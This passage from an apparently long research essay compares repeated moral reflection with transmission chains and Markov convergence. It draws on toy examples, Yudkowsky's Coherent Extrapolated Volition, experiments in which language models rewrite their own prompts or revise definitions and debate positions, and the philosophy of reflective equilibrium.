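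Guo and colleagues describe the relationship between retraining and iterated learning as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. They say it is an open question whether this kind of training approximates sampling from a posterior.

Their figures suggest that it didn't here. In their list of steps, the untouched base model writes the first generation's text, which had a structure score of 0.43. If the base model were the prior and each retrained model sampled from a posterior, the score should have stayed at 0.43, because a chain that starts at the prior stays there. Instead, it went up to 0.47 and down to 0.31.

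One likely reason is how the models produced text. By default, the researchers used a temperature of 0.8, which favours probable words, and excluded the least probable words. A model can therefore give a rare form some probability but almost never write it. Guo and colleagues treat a low temperature as a tighter bottleneck, and lowering it made the score peak earlier. In the theorem, though, a bottleneck only limits how much data passes between learners, while temperature changes how learners turn a hypothesis into data. This difference matters because changing how learners produce data can move the endpoint, as can the habit of overusing the common name in the experiments with people.

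The two unfiltered chains in the table ended with similar scores, 0.31 and 0.33, and Guo and colleagues take this as consistent with convergence to the prior. It is consistent with the chains losing the influence of their seed texts, but the score of the chain that started from ordinary text was still falling quickly in the last few generations, so the chains may not have reached their endpoint. Two bodies of text can also have the same score and differ in many other ways.

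The quality filter opens the chain, because the judging model adds information that the text didn't contain. Keeping the original human text in the training set also opens the chain, since every model then learns directly from that text, and Guo and colleagues cite work in which this prevented collapse. A filter mainly protects the features it selects for. Keeping the best 70 per cent reduced the decline in irregular English verb forms over ten generations from 43 per cent to 15 per cent, but didn't stop it, because a passage can answer a question just as well with *wringed* in it.

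## When repeated reflection on values works like a transmission chain

Suppose Nadia reconsiders once a year how much weight people who will live centuries from now deserve. She writes down a number from 0 to 100, where 100 means that a future person counts as much as someone alive today. The next year she reads that number, thinks about the question again and writes a new one. Each part of this routine has a counterpart in a transmission chain.

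| Transmission chain | Nadia's reflection |
|---|---|
| Seed | The number she started with |
| Data | The number she wrote last time, or her memory of it |
| Hypothesis | The view she reaches after thinking |
| Inductive bias | Her dispositions to judge, such as which arguments move her |
| Generation | One yearly review |

Chains with a single member are not unusual. In the experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues, each person's answer on one trial determined what that person saw on the next. But the computer turned each answer into a question about a different man, so participants could take every question as new, whereas Nadia knows that the number in front of her is her own.

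How she should treat last year's number depends on how she reached it. If it rested on good reasons that she has since forgotten, it is some evidence. If it came only from her dispositions, it is no evidence about future people, and she might as well start again. If she treats it as independent evidence, she counts her dispositions twice, once in the old number and again in her reaction to it.

Suppose a weight of 40 feels natural to her, and each year she moves 30 per cent of the way from her last answer towards 40. If she starts at 90, she writes 75, then 64.5, then about 57. After ten reviews she is at 41.4. If she had started at 10, she would be at 39.2.

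### Extrapolated volition

One proposal for AI relies on the endpoint of such a process. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that a very powerful AI should start by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. He would ask for B if he knew this, so in that sense he wants B.

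In other examples, supplying a missing fact isn't enough. Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would have the AI predict that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, and so leave the killing out of its account of what Fred wants.

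Yudkowsky describes his own moral thinking as chipping away at a question, and says he wants the AI to extrapolate this process. In the LessWrong entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI repeats its prediction for humanity as a whole and picks out the desires that converge.

"Converge" has a stricter meaning here than in the theorem. Suppose Nadia's views settle into a pattern where she gives future people equal weight 30 per cent of the time and less weight otherwise. The chain has converged mathematically, but Yudkowsky would say her volition has a lot of "spread", his word for how unpredictable or random someone's extrapolated wishes are. In his plan, an early-stage AI that found too much spread or self-contradiction would ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

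Future people also show why it matters whose reflection the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky's starting procedure takes its wishes from people who already exist, so future people would count for as much as present people would want them to after reflection. This holds even though he writes that the future could contain trillions of lives or far more, which might seem to outweigh the six billion people alive when he wrote.

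### The argument and its premises

We can now say exactly what it would take for reflection to lose its starting point and end up reflecting the reflector:

- Each round of revision depends only on the result of the last one.
- The rule for revising stays the same.
- Every view can eventually lead to every other, and the views don't run in a fixed cycle.
- No outside evidence enters after the start.

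If the first three premises hold and the number of possible views is finite, the earlier result about Markov chains implies that the chance Nadia holds any given view in the distant future doesn't depend on the view she started with. The fourth premise, that no evidence comes in, means the endpoint depends only on Nadia and how she conducts her reviews. If she received the same kind of evidence every round, her starting point could still stop mattering, but the endpoint would depend partly on that evidence.

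As with any chain, the endpoint is her prior only if she also revises her views as a Bayesian sampler would. Sampling is implausible here because someone who wants to know what is right will usually adopt the view that seems best. That makes her a maximiser, and maximisers can end up holding a view much more or much less often than their prior would suggest.

Experiments in which people match probabilities are weak evidence about how anyone settles a moral question. For values, it is therefore safer to say that the endpoint reflects the person's dispositions than that it reveals their prior.

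### What the reflector remembers

The premise that each round depends only on the last result is false for anyone who remembers their earlier reasoning or keeps good records of it. Nadia might keep the considerations that first persuaded her, along with her conclusion. Suppose her prior for giving future people equal weight is 0.3, and she judges those considerations twice as likely to come up if equal weight is right as if it is wrong. Her confidence in equal weight then becomes 6/13, or 46 per cent.

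If she goes back to the same considerations each year and counts them once, she gets 46 per cent every time. Even if she samples a view at each review, the chance that she picks equal weight stays at 46 per cent. She doesn't drift towards her prior of 30 per cent, because each review works from the original considerations instead of from what the last review produced.

She could also make the opposite mistake and become too confident, by taking last year's confidence as her new prior and then counting the same considerations again. Her confidence would rise from 46 to 63 to 77 per cent, and would exceed 99 per cent after ten reviews, even though she had learned nothing new since the first.

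Real people fall somewhere in between. *Bartlett revisited* compared one person's repeated recall with recall along a chain, using word lists that tend to make people remember a related word that wasn't there. These false words were about as common in chains as in repeated recall, but they made up a growing share of the words recalled in chains because the real words were disappearing. Something similar could happen to Nadia if she forgets her original reasons. The thoughts that come naturally to her would then make up more of each review, even if her dispositions had no stronger effect than before.

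The time between reviews probably matters too. Bartlett found that people's recall of a prose passage got worse over repeated tests, whereas other researchers found improvement with poetry and pictures. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, traced the disagreement mainly to the interval between tests. Someone who returns to a moral question the next morning may therefore remember much more of their earlier reasoning than someone who returns after several years. But these experiments measured memory for words and pictures, so they don't show whether people forget the reasons for their values at the same rate.

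An AI that extrapolated a person's values from a complete model of their mind wouldn't have to depend on the last written answer. Yudkowsky allows for a full readout of Fred's brain state. The original reasons might still be lost, depending on how the AI ran the later rounds. If it passed a summary from one simulated Fred to the next, the problem of summarising summaries would return.

### Reasoning without new observations

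Suppose Nadia adopts a simple rule: people's interests count for 3 per cent less with every year that separates them from the present. It seems modest when she thinks about next year or the year after. Then she works out what it implies for people five centuries from now:

```
1 / 0.97^500 ≈ 4,100,000
```

By her rule, one death today matters as much as 4.1 million deaths in 500 years. She finds this absurd and drops the rule. She has made no new observation, and she already had everything she needed for the calculation.

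An ideal Bayesian learner couldn't have this experience. In the standard model, the learner already knows everything that follows from each hypothesis, so only new data can change the posterior. The learner also starts with a complete list of hypotheses. Griffiths and Kalish note that the learner considers only hypotheses with positive prior probability. The model therefore can't represent Nadia thinking of a view that had never occurred to her, such as a rule in which the yearly reduction itself shrinks over time.

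This is a serious gap in the comparison with transmission chains, because much of what people call moral reflection consists of finding contradictions and inventing better alternatives. It also means someone reflecting can improve in one clear sense without outside evidence, by dropping combinations of views that cannot all be true.

But Nadia can be consistent whichever view she gives up. After the calculation, she could stop discounting future lives, switch to a rule with a shrinking reduction, or keep her 3 per cent and accept that one present death outweighs millions of distant ones. Someone who trusts simple principles more than reactions to strange cases might choose the last, so dispositions still help determine where the reasoning leads.

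Facts can enter in a similar way. If Nadia learns that some kinds of pollution last for thousands of years, she may change her mind about energy policy. She now knows more about how much present choices affect future people, but she still has to decide how much those effects matter. Reflection can therefore be an open chain for questions about means but a nearly closed one for questions about how much outcomes ultimately matter. Yudkowsky's proposal requires that people "know more", which opens the chain to facts like these. Whether anything could count as evidence about how much outcomes ultimately matter depends on what moral truth is, if there is any.

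### When the standards change

The assumption of a fixed rule fails if Nadia's way of judging changes along with her answers. Suppose she goes by what feels natural while her answers are below 60, which pulls her towards 40. Above 60, she starts to see herself as someone who takes future people seriously, and comes to believe that a person's date of birth shouldn't matter. That standard pulls her towards 95.

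Her answers now rise to 95 if she starts at 90, but only to 40 if she starts at 10. The starting point has a permanent effect, even though she revises her view every year in both cases.

If we describe her state by her answer and her standard together, a fixed rule still takes her from one state to the next, because that rule also determines which standard she uses at which point. But in this example her starting point still matters. Each standard keeps her within a range of answers that she can't leave, so not every state can lead to every other. If chance occasionally carried her across the line at 60, in both directions, her starting point would eventually stop mattering. The endpoint would then describe how she changes her standards as well as what she judges by them.

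Yudkowsky's proposal provides for changes of standard. The first program would work out what program people would want in its place, and the replacement might not extrapolate anyone's wishes. He says different acceptable starting programs might end in different self-consistent attractors, or might all end in nearly the same place. If there were several such endpoints, each best by its own criterion, he would accept any that was a good place to live. He also concedes that the programmers' choices, or even a bird singing outside their window, could have a huge effect on what happens to humanity. So the proposal doesn't assume that the outcome of reflection is independent of its starting point.

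Yudkowsky also wants the AI to predict how people would develop in contact with each other, so the chain has more than one member. He thinks the decisions a person would make alone in a padded cell are a poor guide to what that person would become. This contact makes it riskier to assume that the starting point will stop mattering, because in the earlier simulations of large populations, samplers who learned from several teachers could preserve an initial majority indefinitely.

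### Views that prevent their own revision

Some views about future people could end reflection. If Nadia decides that future people deserve no weight, she may see no reason to return to the question. If she decides that they deserve full weight, she might sign a binding pledge so that she can't back out later. Such views are sinks, like the hypotheses that learners in a chain never leave.

Suppose there are four possible weights: none, a third, two thirds and full. At each review Nadia is equally likely to move one step up or down, but once she reaches none or full, she stays there. Her chance of ending at none is two in three if she starts at a third, and one in three if she starts at two thirds.

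The result is quite different with only one sink. If zero weight is final but Nadia always steps back from full weight to two thirds, she ends at zero from every starting point. This takes an average of five reviews from a third and nine from full weight. An observer who tried every starting point would see perfect agreement, even though Nadia is just as likely to raise the weight as to lower it whenever she is at a third or two thirds. She ends at zero only because it is the one weight at which she stops reconsidering.

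Yudkowsky worries about steps of this sort. He rejects starting with an AI that simply carries out each individual's extrapolated wishes, because individuals acting separately couldn't redesign the rules under which their wishes interact. People who start with a collective procedure could switch to an individual one, but they couldn't switch back. He therefore says that a starting procedure shouldn't have already taken any one-way steps.

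### Four changes that would reveal more

To find out what controls the endpoint, one can change one part of the process at a time. A slightly more general version of Nadia's rule shows what to expect:

```
new answer = k × last answer + d × natural answer + e × answer the evidence supports
long-run answer = (d × natural answer + e × answer the evidence supports) / (d + e)
```

The weight k measures how much of her last answer she keeps, d how strongly her dispositions affect the new one, and e how strongly outside evidence does. The three weights add up to one. In her original routine, k was 0.7, d was 0.3 and e was 0, because there was no outside evidence.

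| Change | Weights (k, d, e) | Long-run answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original routine, starting at 90 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 40 |
| Different start, at 10 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 40 |
| Different reflector, to whom 70 feels natural | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 70 |
| More of the last answer carried forward | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 40 |
| Yearly evidence that supports 90 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 52.5 |

**A different starting point** does not change the long-run answer in this model. If it did change where a real reflector ended up, that could be because the process had not run for long enough, because it had more than one sink, or because the reflector was still using the reasons that came with the starting point. The starting point is also hard to change, since an experimenter can hand Nadia a note with 10 on it instead of 90 but can't make her forget what she used to think. Language models are easier to test because every run can begin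 from an identical copy.

**Changing the reflector** moves the answer all the way from 40 to 70. If both cases included the yearly evidence, the answer would move from 52.5 to 75, so evidence makes the reflector matter somewhat less. Both reflectors need the same information and procedure. Otherwise, the difference might come from what they know or how they were told to reflect.

**Carrying more forward** makes the influence of Nadia's starting point last longer. That influence halves about every seven reviews when k is 0.9, compared with every two when k is 0.7. The endpoint stays the same because she is only carrying forward more of her conclusion. If she also carried forward her original reasons, they would act as evidence at every review and could move the endpoint. A change in the endpoint would therefore suggest that her shorter notes left out something she considers relevant. It could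 also mean that she is a maximiser, since the amount passed on affects where maximisers end up.

Added evidence changes the answer, but so would anything else that pushed in the same direction every year. The formula gives the same 52.5 if e stands for a friend who always argues for 90, or for a fashionable opinion that Nadia would like to share. The change shows that her reflection responds to what she hears. To show that it responds to good reasons in particular, we would have to compare good arguments with bad ones that sound equally persuasive, which requires some way to tell good arguments from bad.

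### Why agreement from different starts isn't enough

Suppose there is a correct weight for future people and it is 40. Omar can reliably detect this weight, and he has no dispositions that pull him towards any number. Each year he moves 30 per cent of the way from his last answer towards what he detects. If he starts at 90, he writes 75, then 64.5, then about 57.

These are exactly Nadia's answers. The two sequences also match from every other starting point, so testing Nadia and Omar from a thousand different starts would show no difference between them. But if the correct weight were 80, Omar would end at 80 and Nadia would still end at 40.

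Researchers could look up the correct lifespans and compare them with where people's chains had ended. They could also have asked about a species with a different lifespan and checked whether an informed person's answers changed to match. Nobody can look up how much weight future people should get, or vary the correct weight to see whose answers change with it.

Dependence on the starting point isn't always a fault, either. Suppose a third person, Lena, began with excellent reasons for a weight of 40, kept a record of them and still holds that view. If she had begun with worse reasons, she would hold a worse view today. She would therefore fail a test that required every starting point to lead to the same endpoint. Nadia would pass that test, even though only Lena's answer depends on good reasons.

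## Experiments in which language models repeatedly revise their own values or judgements

Language models are easier to restart than people, and several recent experiments have let them repeatedly revise their own values, answers or definitions. Different models tended to end up with different ones. It is much less clear whether what a model starts with affects the result, because few of the experiments varied it.

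### Models that write their own instructions

A system prompt is text that a model receives before a conversation begins, usually from a developer, describing what the model is and how it should behave. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to write their own. Every run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and adopted or rejected it. After adopting a draft, it wrote a handover message, and the next round started from the new prompt. The model could declare itself finished at any point, and most runs that it did not end this way stopped after 20 versions.

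Stroganov's experiment is nearly a closed chain. The model's training stayed fixed, it wrote its own test questions, and only Stroganov's instruction came from outside. One instruction set no goal and let the model use the tools freely. Another asked it to make itself happier, and a third asked it to make a better version of itself, without defining "better". Stroganov ran each model three times with each instruction, for 54 runs in total.

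| Model | Finished, no goal | Finished, "happier" | Finished, "better" | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4% |

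All 18 runs of the two Claude models ended with a statement that the work was finished, 14 of them within three versions. Several Opus runs included the question of whether it was improving things or "rearranging deck chairs". Only one of GPT-4o's nine runs finished. Stroganov extended one of the others to 101 versions, and it still didn't finish.

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model rather than the instruction. That is right for the Claude models, but the instruction made a large difference for the other four, which finished 9 of 12 runs when they had no goal, 3 of 12 when asked to become happier and 1 of 12 when asked to become better. A technical limit ended Grok-4's three unfinished runs after 18 or 19 versions.

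A chain also hasn't necessarily converged in the mathematical sense when the model labels a version final. The model has stopped reconsidering, as Nadia did when she reached zero. A chain that ends after two versions has had little time to lose the influence of its starting point.

### The values in the prompts

To find out which values the prompts expressed, Stroganov had Claude Sonnet 4.5 split the first and last prompt of each run into separate statements and label them. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, and were already present in the first version. Helpfulness met the same threshold for every model except GPT-4o, where it appeared in only four runs. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value.

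Of the three shared values, only honesty is clearly moral. One might expect any assistant to mention clarity and curiosity when describing how to do its job well. All three values appeared in the first version, so one round of writing would have been enough to find them, much as one summary was enough to reveal ChatGPT's biases in the retelling chains.

The labels also depend on a model's phrasing. Claude Sonnet never named safety as a value, but Stroganov found that the Claude models treated safety as a rule to follow. One of Sonnet's runs ended with an eight-word prompt: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt doesn't mention helpfulness, but a model can drop a value from its prompt and still act on that value because of its training.

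Stroganov also compared the sets of values that prompts mention, using keywords to identify 14 values such as honesty, care and playfulness. The overlap between two prompts is the number of values that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one prompt mentions honesty, curiosity and care, and another mentions honesty, curiosity and clarity, they share two values out of four, so their overlap is 0.5.

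Final prompts overlapped by 0.59 on average when they came from the same model and by 0.48 when they came from different models. When Stroganov shuffled the models' names at random, the same-model average fell to 0.49, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But the difference is modest and varies a lot between models. GPT-5.1's final prompts had an average overlap of 0.77 with each other, although it rarely finished. Sonnet declared itself finished every time it tried to become happier, yet the final prompts from those runs overlapped by only 0.28, less than the average for prompts from different models. Much of this is probably because those prompts were short and so contained few keywords.

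Stroganov then asked the models about their values directly, with no system prompt and no rewriting. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available, but for each of the other five models, the final prompts overlapped more with that model's own direct answers than with the other models' answers. The difference was largest for GPT-4o (0.17) and Opus (0.15) and smallest for Grok-4 (0.03). Large differences were hardly possible, because the direct answers typically mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 values.

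So the endpoints do reflect the model's own values, which it had before it began rewriting. But since every run started from an empty prompt, we can't tell whether rewriting would have removed a different set of values. A model that starts with its usual values and hardly changes them would produce the same overlap as one that returns to them from any starting point.

These measures also describe what the prompts say. To test whether new prompts changed behaviour, Stroganov generated answers to the models' own test questions under an old prompt and its replacement. The same model then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each, and chose again with the order reversed. GPT-4o's choice changed with the order in all 20 comparisons, so it had no reliable preference for either answer. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from the older prompt eight times and the answer from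 the newer prompt three times. Opus preferred the answer from the newer prompt in seven of ten comparisons, but in five of those seven the newer prompt was a first prompt compared with no prompt at all.

### When a process never settles

In its attempts to become happier, Gemini-3 Pro produced a series of characters, each of which criticised the one before. The Weaver took pleasure in tying threads together. Its successor, the Gardener, objected that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. A later version found the Gardener's responsibilities a burden and became the Resonator, which was followed by the Prism.

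In one 20-version run, the Gardener (or the closely related Cultivator) appeared four times, and the Weaver, the Resonator and the Prism appeared three times each. No character lasted, but the process could still have a stable long-run distribution, as the owls and cats did. If Gemini went through thousands of versions, the Gardener might account for a steady fifth of them. The order of the characters varied, so the run wasn't stuck in a fixed cycle that would have prevented convergence.

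One run ended with the Gardener, one with a character devoted to resonance, and one with the Stellar Prism. All three resemble characters that the first run visited. The runs may therefore have been moving among the same few characters and stopped at different ones, although the final prompts alone suggest that they diverged. Three runs of 20 versions are far too few to check this.

GPT-4o kept changing the wording of its prompt throughout its long run. About 30 per cent of the distinct words in each new prompt were absent from the previous one, but the length stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run. From version 49 to version 50, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections and replaced words such as "Enhanced" and "Adaptive" with "Unbounded" and "Dynamic". In a process like this, the exact wording may never settle, even if broader features do, such as the prompt's length and the values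 it mentions.

GPT-5.1 is a harder case because, when asked to become happier, it kept adding permissions to feel good about itself, and its prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800. A text that keeps growing can't have a stationary distribution, because it never returns to its earlier states. The values it mentions could still settle even if the text keeps growing, and 20 versions don't show whether the growth would have levelled off.

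### Self-criticism with and without an outside check

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) tested what happens when models repeatedly try to improve an answer. Three small models worked on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective questions, revising each answer over ten rounds. There were 144 of these sequences. In half of them, the model saw only its last answer. In the other half, it also received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a verified fact.

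DeVilling measured how much of the text changed from one round to the next, on a scale where 0 means no change.

| Model, without an outside check | Change in rounds 1–2 | Change in rounds 6–7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.172 | 0.071 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.143 | 0.023 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.265 | 0.167 |
| All three | 0.193 | 0.087 |

The answers changed less and less as the revisions went on, but on arithmetic and code, where DeVilling could check them, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. In the sequences of revisions that included an outside check, the amount of change rose from 0.148 just before the check to 0.190 just after.

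That rebound is weak evidence that the check helped, because a model that receives a new fact will change its text to include it. DeVilling reports no accompanying gain in accuracy. The models also had instructions to improve their answers without adding new information, which alone would tend to reduce the changes.

DeVilling's results don't establish the claim that any system fed only its own output must approach a fixed point. Only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences met the study's main criterion for levelling off, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was still changing about a sixth of its text in the later rounds. The mathematics doesn't require a fixed point either, as the example of the owls and cats shows.

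A system can learn from its own output by reasoning about it, as Nadia did when she worked out what her 3 per cent rule implied. A model could in principle find a contradiction in its last answer in the same way. These three models, all released in 2024, mostly didn't manage it, but newer ones might do better.

### Repairing definitions

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case it gets wrong, then changing the definition to fix the error. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models do this for 20 concepts. Some of these, such as lying, cheating, forgiving and consenting, have a moral side. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition for each concept. One copy of a model then proposed a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated.

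For instance, the first definition of a game was an activity done for fun. The model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who is playing a game but isn't having fun. All five human judges accepted the counterexample.

In the longest chains, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the results. The definitions became slightly more accurate in the first two rounds and then stopped improving, while their average length grew from 11 words to 95. The share of counterexamples that Opus considered valid fell from 48 per cent to 9 per cent.

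Valid counterexamples should become rarer if the definitions are getting better. But accuracy stopped improving early, and the chains kept going. A model that revises a definition to answer a bad objection adds an unnecessary condition, which later models then have to work with. As a result, the definitions often became lists of special cases.

The human judges were stricter than Opus. On a sample of 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of chains in which Opus played both parts, they accepted 32 per cent on average, while Opus accepted 60 per cent. One bad counterexample used a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away to refute the idea that neighbours live close together. The judges replied that two miles can be close in the countryside.

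In the chains where Opus played both parts, Drucker and Mahowald gave some copies only the latest definition and others all the earlier definitions and objections too. About 36 per cent of counterexamples were valid without the history and 35 per cent with it. Access to the history made no clear difference here, although remembering earlier reasons can keep a person from drifting.

Some parts of a definition could be stable while others appeared and disappeared. Nearly every chain for "to forgive" included giving up resentment. In the chains for "expert", the requirement to understand the principles of a subject appeared or disappeared about four times in ten rounds. Since every chain for a concept began with the same definition, we can't say whether the stable parts came from the model, the first definition or the concept itself.

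This is the closest of these experiments to how philosophers revise moral principles, and it suggests that more rounds of objection and reply don't necessarily lead to better principles. Drucker and Mahowald didn't have human philosophers play the same game, so it is unclear how far the result applies to people.

### Conversations that turn spiritual

A model can also influence itself by talking to a copy of itself. Anthropic described the best-known case in 2025, in the system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4, and called it the "spiritual bliss" attractor. According to Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, more than 90 per cent of the conversations between copies of Claude began with philosophy, moved on to gratitude and ended in symbols and very few words. A transcript in the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*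 ends with the two copies exchanging "Namaste" and then stage directions for silence.

According to Ko and Geiping, the writer Scott Alexander suggests that each copy reflects back a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. A small bias would build up this way, as the misplaced percentages did in the human chains. This would explain why the tone becomes more intense, but not why it becomes spiritual.

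Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the same ending in seven other models. For each model, they ran five conversations in which two copies exchanged 60 messages with no task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B usually reached the spiritual stage in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't reach it. The pattern therefore also occurs in other companies' models, and it isn't typical of every Anthropic model.

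They also tested whether these conversations changed the models' expressed views. They gave six of the models a finished conversation followed by a 42-question survey about morality, knowledge and human nature. Compared with answers without a conversation, the models' answers moved towards moral relativism and towards the ideas that truth is relative and that nature is conscious. The shift towards moral relativism also occurred after conversations that never became spiritual.

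This is some of the most direct evidence that a model's stated moral outlook can change as its own words accumulate. But the survey followed only one conversation per model, and the opening instructions, which gave the models freedom to explore, may have influenced their answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the conversations moved more answers than the opening instructions alone, but that a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care for all beings could move more than half of the survey's positions without any conversation.

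Such shifts may not be deep changes of belief. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined a model's internal activity during a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious. The representations relevant to the question flipped back and forth as the model played each side. The paper interprets this as role-playing rather than a more basic change in what the model knows or believes. If so, a model could express moral relativism after a long conversation because it is staying in character, and a new conversation might restore its usual answers.

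### Changing both the start and the model

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* comes closest to varying both the starting view and the model that reflects on it. Ko and Geiping had models discuss 20 controversial social and policy questions for 20 turns. When copies of one model talked without an assigned side, each model settled at its own level of support on a scale from 1 to 5. Grok 4.1 was on the supportive side, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below the midpoint.

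In other debates, Ko and Geiping paired different models and told one to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle, whichever side they were assigned. A GPT model assigned to oppose the proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

Each model's assigned side, along with reasons for it, stayed in its system prompt for the whole debate, so it was more than a starting point. In Nadia's case, this would be like the friend who argues for 90 every year. If a model keeps its assigned view, it may simply be following instructions, and if it changes its view, the other model may have influenced it.

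Ko and Geiping measured that influence by comparing each model's last message with where it ended up when it talked to itself. A score of 0 means the partner didn't pull the model away from its usual endpoint, and 1 means the model moved all the way to the partner's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. The endpoint of a group could therefore depend heavily on which models are in it, as it did in the chains of people with strong and weak biases. But the scores are based on whole messages, so they reflect style as well as opinion.

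*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) started conversations between two models with a variety of opening sentences. Many of the conversations became repetitive. That alone doesn't show that the opening sentences stopped influencing them, because each conversation could end up repeating something different.

None of these studies starts models from different moral views and lets each one revise its view over many rounds, and none has a model repeatedly correct the same moral judgement.

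Stroganov's method could be adapted to do both. Instead of starting with an empty prompt, some runs could start with a prompt that gives future people a weight of 10, and others with one that gives them 90. Each model would revise the prompt many times, receiving only the latest version, without the handover messages. If each model's runs converged on the same weight from both starting points, but that weight differed between models, the endpoint would depend on the model and not on the starting weight.

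## Whether convergence in reflection would be evidence of moral truth

Reflective equilibrium is one of the best-known methods for revising one's values. A person starts with judgements they already hold, looks for principles that would explain them, and adjusts both until they fit together. Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, associates the method mainly with the philosopher John Rawls, who introduced the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

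*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) gives an example with three judgements about killing. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. Someone who holds all three judgements might consider the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. This principle explains the first and third judgements but contradicts the second, so the person can either reject it or keep it and conclude that diverting the trolley is wrong.

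Either choice restores consistency, so two people can start with the same judgements and end up disagreeing. Suppose Ruth and Ivan face a similar choice, the one Nadia faced when she saw what her 3 per cent discount implied for the distant future. Ruth stops discounting future lives, while Ivan keeps the discount and accepts what follows from it. After both have spent years on the question, heard the same arguments and removed every contradiction they can find, their views are stable but they still disagree.

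If moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, Ruth and Ivan can't both be right. If they had agreed, their agreement alone wouldn't have shown that they had found the truth.

### Coherence and bad starting judgements

Critics have long doubted that fitting judgements together makes them more likely to be true. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that coherence supports a set of beliefs only if some of them are credible for another reason. Peter Singer had pointed out in 1974 that many ordinary moral judgements come from abandoned religious doctrines, or from customs that suited a society long ago. Principles that fit such judgements will preserve their mistakes.

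In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgements include a duty to kill people at random from time to time. This person could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and end up with principles that support the killing. If we think their view is still unjustified, then justification must depend on more than reflective equilibrium.

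Defenders reply that the method has safeguards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, we should start with considered judgements, which are those we made in circumstances suited to moral thinking. The wide version of the method also requires us to examine rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them. These safeguards should exclude judgements that come from anger, haste or ignorance of the alternatives. They are less likely to remove a bias that persists when someone is calm and well informed, since the bias will also affect how that person assesses the rival arguments.

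The philosopher Catherine Elgin has developed another reply: starting judgements have some credibility of their own. Coherence can then add to that credibility, as it does when several partly reliable witnesses tell the same story. This answers Brandt directly, but the dispute is then over whether moral judgements are like partly reliable witnesses.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can also point out that every other method has to start from some assumptions. We reject random killing because of our own moral judgements, and a critic who threw out all moral judgements would have nothing left to reason from. This is a good reason to use the method, but it doesn't show that the method leads to the truth, since even the best method we have could go wrong.

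### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Much of this debate has relied on loose descriptions of the method. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a procedure that a computer can run. They give each combination of judgements and principles a score:

```
score = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness
```

Account measures how closely the judgements match what the principles imply. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a great deal. Faithfulness is high when the person has denied or dropped few of the judgements they started with. The weights on these three measures add up to one.

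The simulated person chooses the principles that score best given their current judgements, then the judgements that score best given those principles. They repeat these two steps until nothing changes. The process always stops, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of principles and judgements.

The model doesn't lose the influence of its starting judgements the way many transmission chains do, because those judgements count towards the score in every round and the process stays at any endpoint it reaches. Tied scores can also affect the result.

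Beisbart and colleagues show this with an example that has two principles, here called P and Q, and five starting judgements, a to e. P implies a, b and c but contradicts d. Q implies c, d and e but contradicts b. P and Q also contradict each other, so nobody can hold both. Two endpoints have equally high scores:

| | Principle | Starting judgements kept | Starting judgement reversed | Starting judgement dropped |
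|---|---|---|---|---|
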